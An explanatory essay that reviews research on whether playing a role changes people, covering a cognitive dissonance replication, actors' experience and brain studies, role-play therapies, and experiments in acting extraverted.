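The writers' average of 2.6 was still well below the midpoint of 5, so they firmly opposed the increase in fees, though a little less than before. The essay accounts for only half of their one-point shift. The students who wrote about other policies also became half a point more favourable, perhaps because they had read that a committee was seriously considering the increase, or because they were now answering in a laboratory, whereas most had filled in the earlier questionnaire online.

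The cause of that half point is less clear. Sleegers told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, that the effect of the essay "tends to support the core hypothesis of cognitive dissonance theory". Festinger's original idea was about inconsistency, and other psychologists later made choice essential. The students' feelings give the dissonance explanation some support. On a five-point scale, high-choice students who wrote for the increase averaged 2.1 for feeling uncomfortable and 2.6 for feeling conflicted, compared with 1.9 for both among students who wrote about something else. Vaidis and colleagues take this as evidence against Bem, because self-perception doesn't involve discomfort.

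But the discomfort people feel while writing an essay may not be what changes their minds. If it were, the students who felt worst should have moved furthest, and adjusting for how students felt should have narrowed the gap between the two groups. Instead, among the high-choice students who argued for the increase, each additional point of discomfort went with an attitude 0.28 points less favourable. Adjusting for discomfort widened the gap between the groups from 0.46 to 0.51 points, and adjusting for conflict widened it to 0.63.

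A defender of Festinger could reply that, in his theory, changing your mind relieves discomfort. Students reported their feelings only after giving their opinion, so those who had changed their minds may have remembered the essay as easier than it was. Students who detested the increase would also have found the essay more unpleasant and been harder to persuade, which could hide a real effect of discomfort. Vaidis and colleagues didn't design the study to test the role of feelings, and they are cautious about these analyses. Still, discomfort is what distinguishes dissonance from rival explanations here, and nothing in the data shows that it changed students' opinions.

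The missing effect of choice is also hard to explain with Bem's theory. A sensible observer would infer less about a writer's views from an essay written on instruction than from one written freely, so students who judged their own views as an observer would should have done the same. Perhaps they made too little allowance for the instructions, as people often do when they judge others.

Self-persuasion explains the result more easily, because students who look for reasons to raise fees may find some good ones whether or not they volunteered. Vaidis and colleagues accept that they cannot rule it out. Demand characteristics are also hard to rule out. Students rated the policy right after being asked to defend it, and an effect of 0.26 is about what experimenters get, on average, by deliberately hinting at their hypothesis. The precautions were better than usual, though. The researchers excluded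 students who guessed the study's purpose, and in the two high-choice groups the experimenters didn't know who was writing which essay.

### The dispute over the missing effect

In a commentary on the replication, Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones pointed out that the low-choice students had felt moderately free, with an average rating of 4.44, close to the middle of the scale. These students too may have felt responsible for their essays and changed their attitudes to reduce the discomfort. This is a serious objection because it would explain both main results: the essay writers' attitudes shifted, and the two choice groups did not differ.

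In reply, Sleegers and colleagues compared the low-choice group's rating with those from 61 studies. It was on the high side, but the low-choice groups in nine of the studies had felt even freer, and the researchers had interpreted all nine as supporting dissonance theory. This is a fair reply to people who trust the older literature, although Sleegers and colleagues do not trust it themselves. They also note that psychologists have never agreed on how choice works. If attitudes change more the freer people feel, a gap of two points should have had some effect. If dissonance occurs only once people feel free enough, many of the low-choice students may have passed that point, and the experiment cannot rule this out.

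Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data according to how free the students said they felt. Students who argued for the increase changed their attitudes only if they reported a lot of choice, which fits the original theory. But the researchers had not randomly assigned people to feel free. A student who hates higher fees may feel less free while defending them and may also be harder to persuade, and that alone would produce the pattern. Among students who wrote about other policies, those who felt freer shifted less towards supporting the increase, which dissonance doesn't obviously explain.

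Pauer and colleagues also suggest that the procedure is outdated. Consent forms now stress that taking part is voluntary, and people who click to accept cookies every day may attach little importance to one more choice. Sleegers and colleagues are somewhat sympathetic to this argument but note that researchers kept publishing studies with similar procedures until at least 2019.

The Harmon-Joneses raised several smaller objections. One was that students may have blamed their unease on the pandemic, as Zanna and Cooper's participants blamed the pill. Sleegers and colleagues answer that this would have eliminated the effect of the essay as well, but that holds only if dissonance caused the effect. If the students had persuaded themselves by writing the essay, having the pandemic to blame wouldn't have mattered. Another objection was that the short filler task students did before the essay might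 have made the issue seem less important. Here the reply is stronger: people are nearly always busy with something, so if a few minutes of another activity can eliminate dissonance, it can hardly matter much in everyday life.

Sleegers and colleagues agree that they haven't refuted the theory, since they tested only one procedure. They think the effect is weak, and that if it depends on special conditions, those conditions must be stated in the theory. The evidence favours their view at least on choice, because one very large study found that choice had no effect, and the studies that found large effects were very small.

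Later work has done little to change this. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the dispute, reviews evidence from outside the laboratory on military conscription, fraternity hazing and religious groups whose prophecies failed. It finds that people did not justify what they had been through as dissonance theory suggests they would. The conscripts are weak evidence against the role of choice, though, because they had no choice and so, on the standard theory, no need to justify anything. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* is a registered plan to reanalyse the replication data from 18 countries. Its hypothesis is that the effect is stronger in individualistic countries and among people who see themselves as independent of others. Researchers have also run a version of the essay experiment on GPT-4o, a language model.

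### "I was only playing a part"

The low-choice students' attitudes shifted as much as anyone's, even though they had a role of sorts and could say that they had only done as the experimenter told them. The instructions asked for arguments on one side "whatever one's personal opinion", so no student had reason to think that the essay expressed her own view.

Marta has a better excuse than the students did, however. They may have been pretending to hold an opinion, but they believed that a real committee would read their arguments and might raise fees at their own university because of them. When Marta shouts at a recruit, she and the actor playing him both know that he will go home unharmed. Vaidis and colleagues did not compare a real submission with a pretend one, so we can't tell from their experiment whether her kind of excuse works.

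In 1996, Harmon-Jones and colleagues reported that people changed their attitudes even when what they wrote had no bad consequences, but two of their experiments had only 20 and 22 participants. The university debaters are more informative, because everybody at a tournament knows that the speeches are a game and that no government will act on them. The debaters' beliefs about the facts and their confidence in the case still moved towards the side they drew, so knowing that they were playing a role evidently didn't prevent every kind of self-persuasion. But nobody asked them whether they now approved of the policy, which is what Vaidis and colleagues asked their students.

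A simple, direct test would have one group write in favour of higher fees for the committee, another write the same arguments as a speech for a character in a play, and a third write about something else. If the essay for the committee again had an effect of 0.26 and pretending removed that effect entirely, the study would need about 230 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between the first two groups. If pretending only halved the effect, it would need about 930 in each group. The researchers would also need to measure attitudes again some weeks later, because Vaidis and colleagues measured them as soon as the students had finished writing.

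## Do actors come to resemble the characters they play?

The students who defended higher tuition fees did so for five minutes. An actor may spend months on one part, working out how the character talks, moves and thinks, and then perform it every night. If playing a role changes the player, the change should be clearer in actors than in students or debaters.

Actors and their teachers disagree about what acting involves. In *The Paradox of the Actor*, the eighteenth-century French philosopher Denis Diderot argued that great actors do not feel their characters' emotions on stage. He thought they study how grief or rage looks and reproduce it calmly, which lets them give the same performance every night. He expected an actor who relies on her feelings to be superb one evening and dull the next.

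Lee Strasberg, a twentieth-century American acting teacher, wanted nearly the opposite. In his Method, which is based on the ideas of the Russian director Konstantin Stanislavski, actors try to feel what their characters feel, often by recalling something similar from their own lives. To play the sergeant, Marta might think back each night to the time she screamed at her brother. Some Method actors stay in character between performances, and many people believe the approach is psychologically dangerous (Panero and Winner, 2021, *Rating the Acting Moment*).

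The Method may change actors more than Diderot's approach does. If Marta makes herself truly angry every night for six weeks, she is practising anger, while Diderot's actor is practising only a stare and a loud voice. But Marta could feel real anger on stage and lose it in the dressing room. And if Bem was right about self-perception, the stare and the voice might be enough to change an actor who feels nothing.

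### What actors feel on stage

The Dutch psychologist Elly Konijn surveyed professional actors in the Netherlands, Flanders and the United States for *Acting Emotions* (2000). The actors mostly reported emotions that come from doing a difficult job in public, such as tension, concentration and excitement, and these often didn't match the character's emotions. For example, an actor sobbing over a dead child may mainly feel that the scene is going well. These findings are closer to Diderot's account than to Strasberg's, although Konijn's actors were not calm.

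Answers to surveys like this depend on how actors think they ought to feel. Hetzler, in *Actor Self vs. Character Self*, combined an online survey of actors with interviews. One question, reproduced in *The Survey and Its Results*, asked whether an actor needs to believe what is happening to the character in order to portray it properly. The possible answers ranged from "I don't believe any of it" to "It's like it's happening to me". An actor may choose the second because her teachers told her that good actors believe, in which case her answer reflects her training more than her experience on stage.

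Panero and Winner filmed 44 acting students and 43 other students performing the same short monologue, written for a teenage girl. Two raters, who did not know which students were actors, judged among other things how far each one seemed to "become" the character. The acting students were rated much higher (*d* = 1.82). But their ratings were unrelated to how absorbed, empathetic or detached from themselves they said they were, and only their acting experience predicted how well they did. Diderot would have expected this, since he thought actors did not need to feel the part. The study cannot compare his approach with Strasberg's, however, because 38 of the 44 acting students used something like the Method.

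### Brain activity in character

Some researchers have tried to avoid relying on self-report by measuring brain activity. Brown, Cockett and Yuan (2019), in *The neuroscience of Romeo and Juliet*, scanned 15 young actors, 11 of them women. All but one were theatre students at a Canadian university, and all had trained in method acting. In the scanner, they silently answered questions such as "Would you tell your parents if you fell in love?"

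Each actor answered nine questions as themselves, nine as a close friend would, nine as themselves but in a British accent, and nine as Juliet (for women) or Romeo (for men) at the time of the balcony scene. They took about a minute to get into character, and afterwards rated how far they had been in character at 7.5 out of 10 on average.

Several regions along the midline of the frontal lobe were less active when the actors played Romeo or Juliet than when they answered as themselves. These regions are often active when people think about themselves, so Brown and colleagues suggest that acting may involve a "loss of self". Answering for a friend also reduced activity in the lower part of this area. Both tasks require the actor to work out what someone else would say, whether Juliet or a friend.

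Unexpectedly, speaking with a British accent reduced activity in much the same regions as acting did, though less strongly. This happened even though the researchers had told the actors not to imagine being British and to answer exactly as they normally would, and had checked in a practice session that they could. Brown and colleagues suggest that changing one's voice may be a first step out of oneself. They argue that a person has only one voice and one body, so whatever part of these she gives to somebody else is no longer available for herself.

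Effort may also explain these results. Using an accent, giving a friend's opinions and giving Juliet's opinions all take more effort than speaking as oneself, and these regions may simply be less active when people work harder. The lower part of the area was already less active when actors answered as themselves than when they rested between questions. Answering a question about yourself involves no loss of self, so lower activity there need not indicate one. Brown and colleagues also acknowledge that the actors knew their own and their friends' views but had to make up Juliet's.

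The precuneus, towards the back of the brain, was the only region more active when actors were in character than in all three of the other conditions. Brown and colleagues think this may reflect the "split consciousness" that acting teachers have described for over a century, in which an actor is both herself and somebody else. If they are right, an actor in character does not completely lose herself.

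Greaves, Pinti and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Theater Neuroscience*, studied six professional actors who could move freely while wearing caps that used near-infrared light to track blood oxygen at the front of the brain. Working in pairs, the actors performed short scenes from an adaptation of *A Midsummer Night's Dream*. For comparison, they walked around the room and read prologues aloud. Occasionally a loudspeaker called out one of their names, which they were supposed to ignore. People usually respond more strongly to their own name than to someone else's, so a weaker response in character might suggest that playing the part had suppressed the actor's sense of self.

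When the actors were walking or reading, their brains responded more to their own name than to their partner's at one point on the cap. At another point, their brains responded to their own name during those tasks but not during the scenes. Greaves and colleagues call this consistent with a suppression of the self. The team made a firmer claim in the magazine The Psychologist, writing that they had wanted to see whether actors suppress their sense of self and "found that they do".

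The data are too weak for that. The researchers made five comparisons at each of the 14 points on the cap that gave usable recordings, without correcting for the number of tests. In 70 tests, chance alone would produce three or four significant results on average, and the main analysis found two. It also treated the actors' 19 recordings as if they came from 19 people. A second analysis, meant to allow for this, again found a weaker response in character, but Greaves and colleagues warn that they had too little data for it. The response may also be weaker because an actor who is chasing her partner around the room in character pays less attention to a loudspeaker.

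Four years later, the evidence had barely grown. Greaves (2026), in *Theatre-Neuroscience*, still relied on these two experiments for the claim that acting suppresses the self, and mentioned that another team was repeating the one by Brown and colleagues. Both experiments measured role enactment, which is what happens while actors are in character, rather than carryover. If anything, the second suggests that actors can drop a part quickly, because the pairs swapped roles without trouble after two or three run-throughs of a scene.

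### After the performance

Panero and Winner did measure *dissociation* after the role had ended, though only immediately after. Dissociation is a break in a person's normal connection to their thoughts, feelings or surroundings. Their students filled in a questionnaire before and after the monologue, and one question was whether they had felt as if they were floating above the scene and watching themselves. On a scale from 1 to 5, the acting students' average rose significantly, from 1.92 to 2.08 (*d* = 0.25). The rise among the other students was not quite statistically significant. Panero and Winner take this as a sign that actors dissociate more than other people when they step into a character, but they caution that the effect is small.

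However, the other students' average rose by exactly the same amount, from 1.82 to 1.98, so these figures don't suggest that trained actors react differently from anybody else. They also don't show that playing a character caused the rise, because nobody talked to the camera as themselves for comparison, and being filmed might be enough to make a person feel slightly unreal. Even if an actor did feel detached from herself for a few minutes, that would not make her more like the teenage girl she was playing.

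Hannah and colleagues (1994), in *Acting and Personality-Change*, followed 14 student actors through a production. The actors described themselves on a checklist of adjectives four times: before rehearsals began, halfway through rehearsals, during the run and a month after it ended. The researchers then compared each actor's personality profile with the character's. The results supported their prediction that the actors would grow more like their characters during rehearsals and performances. The researchers also expected the actors to resemble their characters from the start, because directors might cast people who suit the part, but the results did not support this.

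This is the most direct evidence that actors come to resemble their characters, and it comes from 14 people's descriptions of themselves. The confirmed prediction concerned rehearsals and performances, when the students were still working on their parts. Demand characteristics are also a serious worry. The students filled in the same checklist four times and may have believed that a good actor grows into the part, in which case saying they had become more like their characters was also a way of saying they were acting well.

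### Thinking about somebody else

The students' self-descriptions might also have changed because of imagining the characters rather than performing them. To play a character well, an actor has to spend a lot of time imagining what that person thinks and feels, and imagining other people seems to affect how people see themselves even when they don't act anything out.

Meyer, Zhao and Tamir (2019) tested whether imagining another person changes people who aren't playing a role. In their first study, 185 adults began by recalling a series of personal memories (Young, 2019, *Simply imagining other people can change our own sense of self*). The researchers found that imagining someone else could change both how people remembered their own past and how they saw their own personality.

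A later series of experiments, reported in *Simulation induces durable, extensive changes to self-knowledge* (Rubin-McGregor, Zhao and Tamir, 2022), measured how long such changes last. Participants' memories of their own experiences became more like another person's after they imagined that person, and the change lasted at least 48 hours. The effect also spread to related traits. For example, if thinking about how bold a friend is changes how bold you think you are, it may also change how daring you think you are.

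One possible explanation is that people draw on what they know about themselves to imagine someone else. To work out how a friend would feel about being criticised in public, you might recall a time it happened to you and adjust the memory to fit her. Afterwards you may remember the event partly in its adjusted form. *Simulation requires activation of self-knowledge to change self-concept* (2024) supports this account, reporting that people's views of themselves changed more when they imagined someone similar to them. The views of older adults, who are less likely to draw on self-knowledge when they imagine others, changed less.

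If this also applies to actors, playing a slightly more irritable version of themselves might change them more than playing a monster, the kind of role people usually worry about. Marta is kind, so she has little in her own experience to help her imagine the sergeant, and playing him should change her less than it would change a colleague who is already rather strict. None of the experiments described here tested this prediction in a production.

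These experiments are better evidence of cause than the study of 14 student actors, because the researchers controlled whom people imagined. But the experiments changed only how people described themselves, and someone who has just been thinking about a bold friend may call herself bolder without taking any more risks.

### Were they different to begin with?

Actors differ from other people. *The psychology of professional and student actors* (Dumas, Doherty and Organisciak, 2020) compared 104 professional actors, 100 acting students and 92 non-actors on 26 psychological measures. Actors stood out most for the number of creative activities they took part in, their openness to new experiences and their extraversion. A statistical model could tell actors from the others with 92 percent accuracy.

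Selection could easily account for this, since outgoing people who like new experiences are more likely to want to act. The acting students, who had far shorter careers, already resembled the professionals in many ways. Using psychological measures alone, the model was only 68 percent accurate at telling the two groups apart, when guessing would be right about half the time. Some of the remaining difference may also be selection, because most acting students leave the profession within a few years of graduating. Directors also select actors through casting. Dumas and colleagues describe a study by Stacey and Goldberg from about 70 years ago, in which the students whom directors cast regularly were more like professional actors than those they rarely cast.

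Comparing actors with everyone else would be a poor test of resemblance even if acting didn't attract particular kinds of people. If one actor played a murderer and another played a saint, and both came to resemble their characters, they would change in opposite directions and the average might not change. If actors in general tend to be outgoing, that is more likely to come from the people who choose the job, or from the job itself, than from any particular character. To detect the influence of characters, researchers have to compare each actor with the part they play, as Hannah and colleagues did.

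Following students through their training helps to show whether acting changes people or attracts people who already differ. In her doctoral thesis, Panero (2018) describes a study with Michaels and Winner that measured dissociation among students at an acting conservatory before and after six months of training. The researchers expected dissociation to rise, but it did not. The students' scores were already above the level that clinicians use to screen for dissociative disorders when the study began.

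The high scores came mainly from the questions about becoming absorbed in things, which most people do at times. In a second study, art students also scored higher than psychology students, so the explanation may be that imaginative people choose the arts. However, Panero also describes two studies by Thomson and Jaque, who found that actors scored higher than other people on the pathological forms of dissociation as well. Both studies compared actors with non-actors instead of following them over time. Panero and Winner also point out a problem with the questionnaire used in all this work. One of its possible symptoms is becoming so involved in a fantasy that it feels real, which acting students may do as part of their training.

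Acting classes may change people in other ways. Panero and Winner describe a study of boys with a record of delinquent or antisocial behaviour who had trouble seeing things from other people's perspectives. After ten weeks of performing skits, they had improved at this more than boys who did something else. In another study, teenagers who had chosen a year of acting classes got better at understanding what others feel, though they were already better at it than their peers at the start. If acting caused these changes, it probably did so by giving people practice at taking another person's perspective, which they could learn equally well by playing a good or a bad character.

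### What actors say about their roles

Actors often say that their roles affect them. For *Living the Lives of Others*, Hatami (2023) interviewed ten male professional theatre actors and found that their roles tended to affect their sense of identity, although some had more control over this than others. The actors also said that acting was liberating and made them more confident. Acting trainers whom Hatami interviewed agreed that the boundary between actor and role could blur and cause problems.

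In interviews, which can reveal effects that questionnaires miss, some of Hatami's actors described a sense of loss when a run ended. This feeling may not have come from the character. An actor who has spent months with the same company also loses her colleagues, her routine and her wages when the run ends. She might feel just as low after playing someone cheerful, or after finishing any absorbing job. To tell whether the character mattered, a researcher would need to compare actors in the same production who had played very different people.

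Live-action role-players, who act out a story together without a script or an audience, use the word *bleed* for feelings that pass between player and character. A player whose character was betrayed on Saturday may still be cold on Monday towards the colleague who played the betrayer, or a quarrel at work may affect how they play the game. The word is useful because it covers influence in both directions, and an actor's mood can certainly shape how she plays a part. But a player who says she experienced bleed is describing what it felt like, and her account can't show how large the effect was, how long it lasted or whether quarrelling over a board game would have had the same result.

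The best-known stories are about film stars. Dustin Hoffman is said to have stayed awake for three nights to feel like his character in *Marathon Man*, prompting Laurence Olivier to ask him why he didn't try acting. Heath Ledger reportedly shut himself away for up to six weeks and slept two hours a night before playing the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. After he died of an overdose, many people speculated that the role had contributed to his death, but his family denies this.

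Panero and Winner retell both stories, but even if the stories are accurate, neither shows that a character changed an actor. Someone who hardly sleeps for weeks will suffer whatever role he is preparing for. We also hear about these cases because they are striking, while articles rarely cover the many actors who have played killers without apparent harm.

Very few studies measure what actors do after a run ends. Hannah and colleagues waited a month after their production, longer than most, but then collected another checklist. The conservatory study lasted six months and also relied on a questionnaire. Neither recorded whether an actor who had played a bully was ruder to waiters, quarrelled more at home or gave less to charity than one who had played a saint. Some of this would not be hard to find out. Researchers could ask Marta's colleagues how she treats them before rehearsals begin and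 again some months after the last night.

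## Can practising a role relieve symptoms or change personality?

Therapists who use role-play hope that what clients practise will stay with them, whereas a director doesn't mind whether a part stays with the actor after the run. Many therapists also ask clients to try what they have practised with a real boss or mother, but Marta's director would never ask her to play the sergeant with people in her own life.

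Daniel, another invented example, can't say no to anyone. He works most weekends because his manager asks him to, and lies awake resenting it. Three kinds of therapy would each give him a role to practise, but they differ in what the role is meant to change.

### Three parts for one client

George Kelly, an American psychologist, described *fixed-role therapy* in the 1950s. He thought that people sort the world by pairs of opposites, such as kind and cold, and use these pairs to predict what others will do. If Daniel sees people as either obliging or selfish, he will think that refusing his manager makes him selfish, and he will see no third way to behave.

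Kelly would first ask Daniel to describe himself in the third person, as a sympathetic friend might. The therapist then writes a sketch of a character, Paul, who differs from Daniel but isn't his opposite. Paul might be curious and like to find out what people really need when they ask him for something. If Daniel finds Paul believable and likes him, he lives as Paul for about two weeks, at work and at home, without telling anyone. He sees the therapist often to plan the next scenes. Then he drops the part and decides what to keep, since Kelly didn't aim to turn him into Paul. Kelly expected Daniel to notice that people respond differently when he behaves differently, and so to stop treating his view of himself as the only one possible.

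Jacob Moreno's *psychodrama* usually takes place in a group. Orkibi and Feniger-Schaal (2019) describe it in *Integrative systematic review of psychodrama psychotherapy research* as guided role-play that people use to gain insight and work on their problems. Daniel would act out last Friday's conversation, with another member of the group as his manager. In *role reversal*, the two swap parts, so Daniel answers as the manager and hears someone else make his apologies. In *doubling*, a third person stands beside Daniel and says what he may be feeling, such as "I'm furious that you ask me every week", and Daniel accepts or corrects the words. The therapist expects Daniel's understanding to change first. For example, Daniel might realise that the manager asks him only because he always says yes.

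*Behavioural rehearsal* is the simplest of the three. The therapist plays the manager, and Daniel tries to refuse a request. The therapist then points out that he apologised four times and looked at the floor, may show him another way to refuse, and has him try again. Once Daniel can refuse, the therapist makes the manager pushier. Before the next session, Daniel has to turn down a real request. He plays only a slightly bolder version of himself, and the therapist expects his behaviour to change first and his anxiety to fall later, when nothing terrible happens.

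### What the trials show

Researchers have hardly tested fixed-role therapy on its own. In 1970, Thomas Karst and Larry Trexler tried it on students who were afraid of public speaking. It helped more than no treatment, but the trial was very small.

Psychodrama has been tested in more trials, but most are hard to interpret. López-González, Morales-Landazábal and Topa (2021), in *Psychodrama Group Therapy for Social Issues*, found 14 randomised trials and one that was nearly randomised. *Role-playing interventions in adult psychotherapy*, a 2026 review, covers four randomised trials of psychodrama and similar methods. In all four, patients improved on at least one kind of outcome, but the researchers did not consistently report effect sizes or follow patients up. A trial that measures many outcomes is also more likely to show improvement on at least one of them.

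The pooled effects of drama-based treatments look large but are uncertain. *Effectiveness of Drama-Based Intervention in Improving Mental Health and Well-Being* reports an average effect on depression of 0.70 standard deviations, from seven studies with 225 people. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.03 to 1.42, so it includes zero, even though the reported *p*-value is 0.03. Four of the seven studies had no control group, and depressed people often get better without treatment. The average effect on trauma-related disorders was also 0.70, and only one in four of those studies had a control group.

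Even a convincing effect wouldn't show that the role-play was responsible. Several of the nine psychodrama studies in *Investigating the role of drama-based strategies in addressing psychological trauma* combined psychodrama with something else, such as mindfulness, yoga or medication. Patients in group therapy also get company and sympathy, and some may improve because of that.

Behavioural rehearsal has better evidence, mostly from courses in assertiveness or social skills. *Efficacy of Assertiveness Training for Social Anxiety* (2023) combined six randomised trials with 207 participants and found a very large effect (*g* = 1.21, confidence interval 0.49 to 1.92). But the comparison groups were on waiting lists, where people get no attention from a therapist and have no reason to expect to feel better, so almost any treatment looks effective by comparison.

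*Meta-Analysis of Cognitive-Behavioral Treatments for Social Phobia* (Taylor, 1996) covered 42 trials, some of which included a placebo treatment. Social skills training and the placebo were both better than a waiting list. The only treatment significantly better than the placebo combined exposure to feared situations with learning to question frightening thoughts. This doesn't rule out a difference between skills training and the placebo, but it suggests that a good part of the 1.21 would disappear in a fairer comparison.

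People with schizophrenia also take social skills courses. *A meta-analysis of controlled research on social skills training for schizophrenia* (2008) covers 22 randomised trials with 1,521 patients. The effect size was 1.20 on tests of what the course had taught, 0.52 on demonstrations of social and everyday skills, 0.52 on how well patients managed in the community, and only 0.23 on relapse. Patients learned the material and some of it reached their daily lives, but the illness itself changed much less.

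These courses combine role-play with instruction, demonstrations and coaching, so we can't tell from the averages how much the role-play adds. Acting out a refusal is also a form of exposure, because a frightened person faces something close to what they fear. To separate the effect of the acting from that of the rest of the course, researchers would have to give one group the whole course and another the same course with discussion in place of the acting.

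### Acting out a cancer diagnosis

In the best-known experiment on role-play and health, the role-players acted out a cancer diagnosis rather than practising a skill. In 1965, Irving Janis, who had studied improvised speeches with King, and Leon Mann recruited 26 young women who smoked. Some pretended that the experimenter was their doctor. Each acted out waiting for her results, hearing that she had lung cancer and needed an operation at once, and learning that she might well die anyway. The others listened to a recording of one of these sessions, so they received the same information without playing the part.

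Two weeks later, the women who had acted the scene said they were smoking about ten fewer cigarettes a day, while the listeners had cut down by about five. When Mann and Janis contacted the women again after 18 months, the role-players still showed the larger reduction. That follow-up is far longer than in any of the experiments on assigned arguments, and it concerned a daily habit. But the experiment was tiny, and the women counted their own cigarettes. Those who had acted out having cancer in front of the experimenter knew what result he wanted, which may have influenced their reports.

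Other experiments with smokers mostly found smaller effects. In one, 44 men played either the patient or the doctor. After five days, nine of them reported smoking at least eight fewer cigarettes a day. After four months, seven did, including only three of the original nine. The more anxious men expressed stronger intentions to cut down but didn't cut down more, which fits poorly with Janis and Mann's view that fear made smokers cut down.

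Each woman played herself with a tumour rather than another person, and the scene gave her no practice at refusing a cigarette. If the role-play worked, it probably did so by making a familiar danger feel personal. The result therefore doesn't suggest that people come to resemble the characters they play.

### A week as an extravert

Extraverts tend to be happier than introverts, so several psychologists have asked whether acting extraverted would make people feel better. In the last of three studies, Fleeson, Malanos and Achille (2002) brought 47 students into the laboratory in groups of three. Nearly all had scored in the top or bottom fifth on a test of extraversion. The students discussed which items would be most useful after a plane crash and, in a second session, how to solve the campus parking problem. Each student tried to be bold, talkative, energetic, active, assertive and adventurous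 in one discussion, and reserved, quiet, lethargic, passive, compliant and unadventurous in the other.

The students reported much more positive emotion when they acted extraverted (5.2 on average, against 2.3). The gap was more than two and a half standard deviations, which is very large for psychology, and it was as large for introverts as for extraverts. The other students at the table saw nearly the same difference.

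Part of that gap comes from how the researchers measured emotion. Among other things, the questionnaire asked how "active" students had felt, and the instructions had told them to be active in one discussion and passive in the other. A student could therefore score higher just by reporting that he had followed the instructions, and the others at the table would have seen him follow them.

It's also unclear which of the two roles caused the difference. *Pessimistic expectations and poorer experiences* points out that the laboratory studies did not measure mood beforehand. Some included people who were given no instructions, and they behaved more like the people acting extraverted. Most people are fairly lively in conversation anyway, so asking them to be lethargic may have lowered their mood more than asking them to be bold raised it.

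Jacques-Hamilton, Sun and Smillie (2019), in *Costs and Benefits of Acting Extraverted*, tested the idea outside the laboratory by randomly assigning 147 people to one of two roles for a week. One group was to act extraverted whenever they were with others, unless it would be inappropriate. The other was to be unassuming, sensitive, calm and modest, so that both groups had a pleasant-sounding role to keep up. A further 76 people answered questions but did not try to change. Participants received reminders of their role on their phones, along with questions six times a day about how they felt, according to the British Psychological Society's *"Act more like an extravert" intervention has "wholly positive" benefits for many* (2018).

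On average, the people acting extraverted felt more positive emotion than the modest group, felt more like themselves, and were no more tired. Compared with the people who had not tried to change, they felt better only when they looked back on the week, not from moment to moment. Being modest and unassuming all week may have dampened the modest group's mood a little, as being lethargic did in the laboratory.

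Introverts did worse. They didn't manage to act as extraverted as the others. They felt somewhat better in the moment than introverts in the modest group, but at the end they remembered no such benefit and reported more tiredness and negative emotion. They also felt less authentic. They may have remembered the week as worse than it was, since introverts tend to expect acting extraverted to be less fun than it is. But people decide whether to continue something partly by how they remember it.

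Margolis and Lyubomirsky (2020), in *Experimental Manipulation of Extraverted and Introverted Behavior and Its Effects on Well-Being*, did not find this drawback. They had 131 students act extraverted for one week and introverted for another, in random order, and introverts gained as much as extraverts. They emailed students reminders only three times a week, so students may have played the role less constantly. They also described introversion in attractive words (deliberate, quiet and reserved), and before each week they told students that research had shown that week's behaviour to be good for them.

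At the start and after each week, Margolis and Lyubomirsky also asked students what they were like in general, which comes closer to measuring a disposition.

| Change over the week, in standard deviations | First week | Second week |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion, extraverted week first | +0.30 | −0.54 |
| Positive emotion, introverted week first | −0.56 | +0.67 |
| Self-rated extraversion, extraverted week first | +0.12 | −0.14 |
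| Self-rated extraversion, introverted week first | −0.07 | +0.11 |

The students' descriptions of themselves shifted only slightly to match the role, and shifted back as soon as the role changed. Margolis and Lyubomirsky warn against giving this result much weight. Students may have been describing the past week, or giving the answer that seemed to fit their instructions. The last questionnaire came at the end of the second week, so nobody knows what the students were like after they stopped acting.

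### Setting out to change one's personality

A week may be too short. A meta-analysis of 207 studies of clinical treatments found that patients became less neurotic and more extraverted, even though the treatments weren't aimed at personality. *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention* reports that the changes were already noticeable in treatments lasting more than four weeks. Some of this may only be recovery, since a person who is no longer depressed will go out more.

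Hudson and Fraley (2015), in *Volitional personality trait change*, ran two 16-week experiments with healthy people who wanted to change their personalities. People who wanted more of a trait tended to report more of it by the end. Teaching them to make specific plans, such as "if a colleague asks me to lunch, I'll say yes", helped, while the other programme the researchers tried made no difference.

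These are people's own reports of changes they hoped for, so it matters whether anyone else noticed. In a randomised trial of a three-month digital programme with 1,523 participants, people who knew the participants also noticed changes, though smaller ones than the participants saw in themselves. Both groups still reported the changes three months after the programme ended. This is the best evidence here that deliberate practice can alter a disposition, although a friend who knows that someone is trying to become more sociable may be looking for signs of change.

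Newer trials have added other measures. Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly*, gave 165 younger and older adults an eight-week course in person and tested them for up to a year afterwards. Participants came to describe themselves as more extraverted and emotionally stable. An indirect computer test, which is harder to fake than a questionnaire, showed a change in how they saw their extraversion but not their emotional stability. The people whose everyday behaviour and feelings changed most were also the ones who later saw their emotional stability differently, at least on the questionnaire. This wasn't true of extraversion, which is a problem for the simple idea that people become outgoing by acting outgoing.

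In another 2025 trial, *Improving conscientiousness through a smartphone app and telecoaching intervention*, 60 people, most of whom had multiple sclerosis, began and 44 finished. Those who used the app and talked to a coach rated themselves much more conscientious after 12 weeks (*d* = 0.93), while people on the waiting list did not change. That *d* measures the change within the coached group rather than the difference between the groups, and the waiting list is again a weak comparison. A 2026 review, *Volitional Personality Development*, calls for trials in which the comparison group also does something plausible, with reports from acquaintances, measures of behaviour and long follow-ups.

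### How practice might become habit

Therapists who use rehearsal think it needs four things. Daniel has to repeat the refusal until he can do it without planning each word. Somebody has to tell him what he is doing wrong, or he will get better at apologising instead of refusing. He has to use the refusal outside the session, because a habit is tied to the situations in which he learned it, and his manager's office is different from the therapist's. Finally, refusing has to turn out well for him. If his manager says "fine, I'll ask Joanna", he gets a free weekend and learns that refusing is safe. If she punishes him, he will probably go back to saying yes, however well he rehearsed. An improvised speech can change a belief without any of these, because the speaker may have to think of a good reason only once.

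There is fairly direct evidence for practising the behaviour in real life. Hudson and colleagues (2018) let people choose weekly challenges over 15 weeks, each a small behaviour typical of someone with the trait they wanted. Completing challenges was associated with change in the desired direction. Accepting them had no benefit by itself, and people who accepted challenges but didn't complete them tended to change in the opposite direction, according to The Psychologist. The difficulty of the challenges didn't seem to matter.

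However, people were not randomly assigned to complete or fail their challenges. Someone who was already becoming more sociable would have found it easier to start a conversation with a stranger, and so would have completed more challenges. The result for failures fits Bem's self-perception theory as well as it fits rehearsal, because a person who plans to speak to a stranger and then backs out may conclude from his own behaviour that he is shy.

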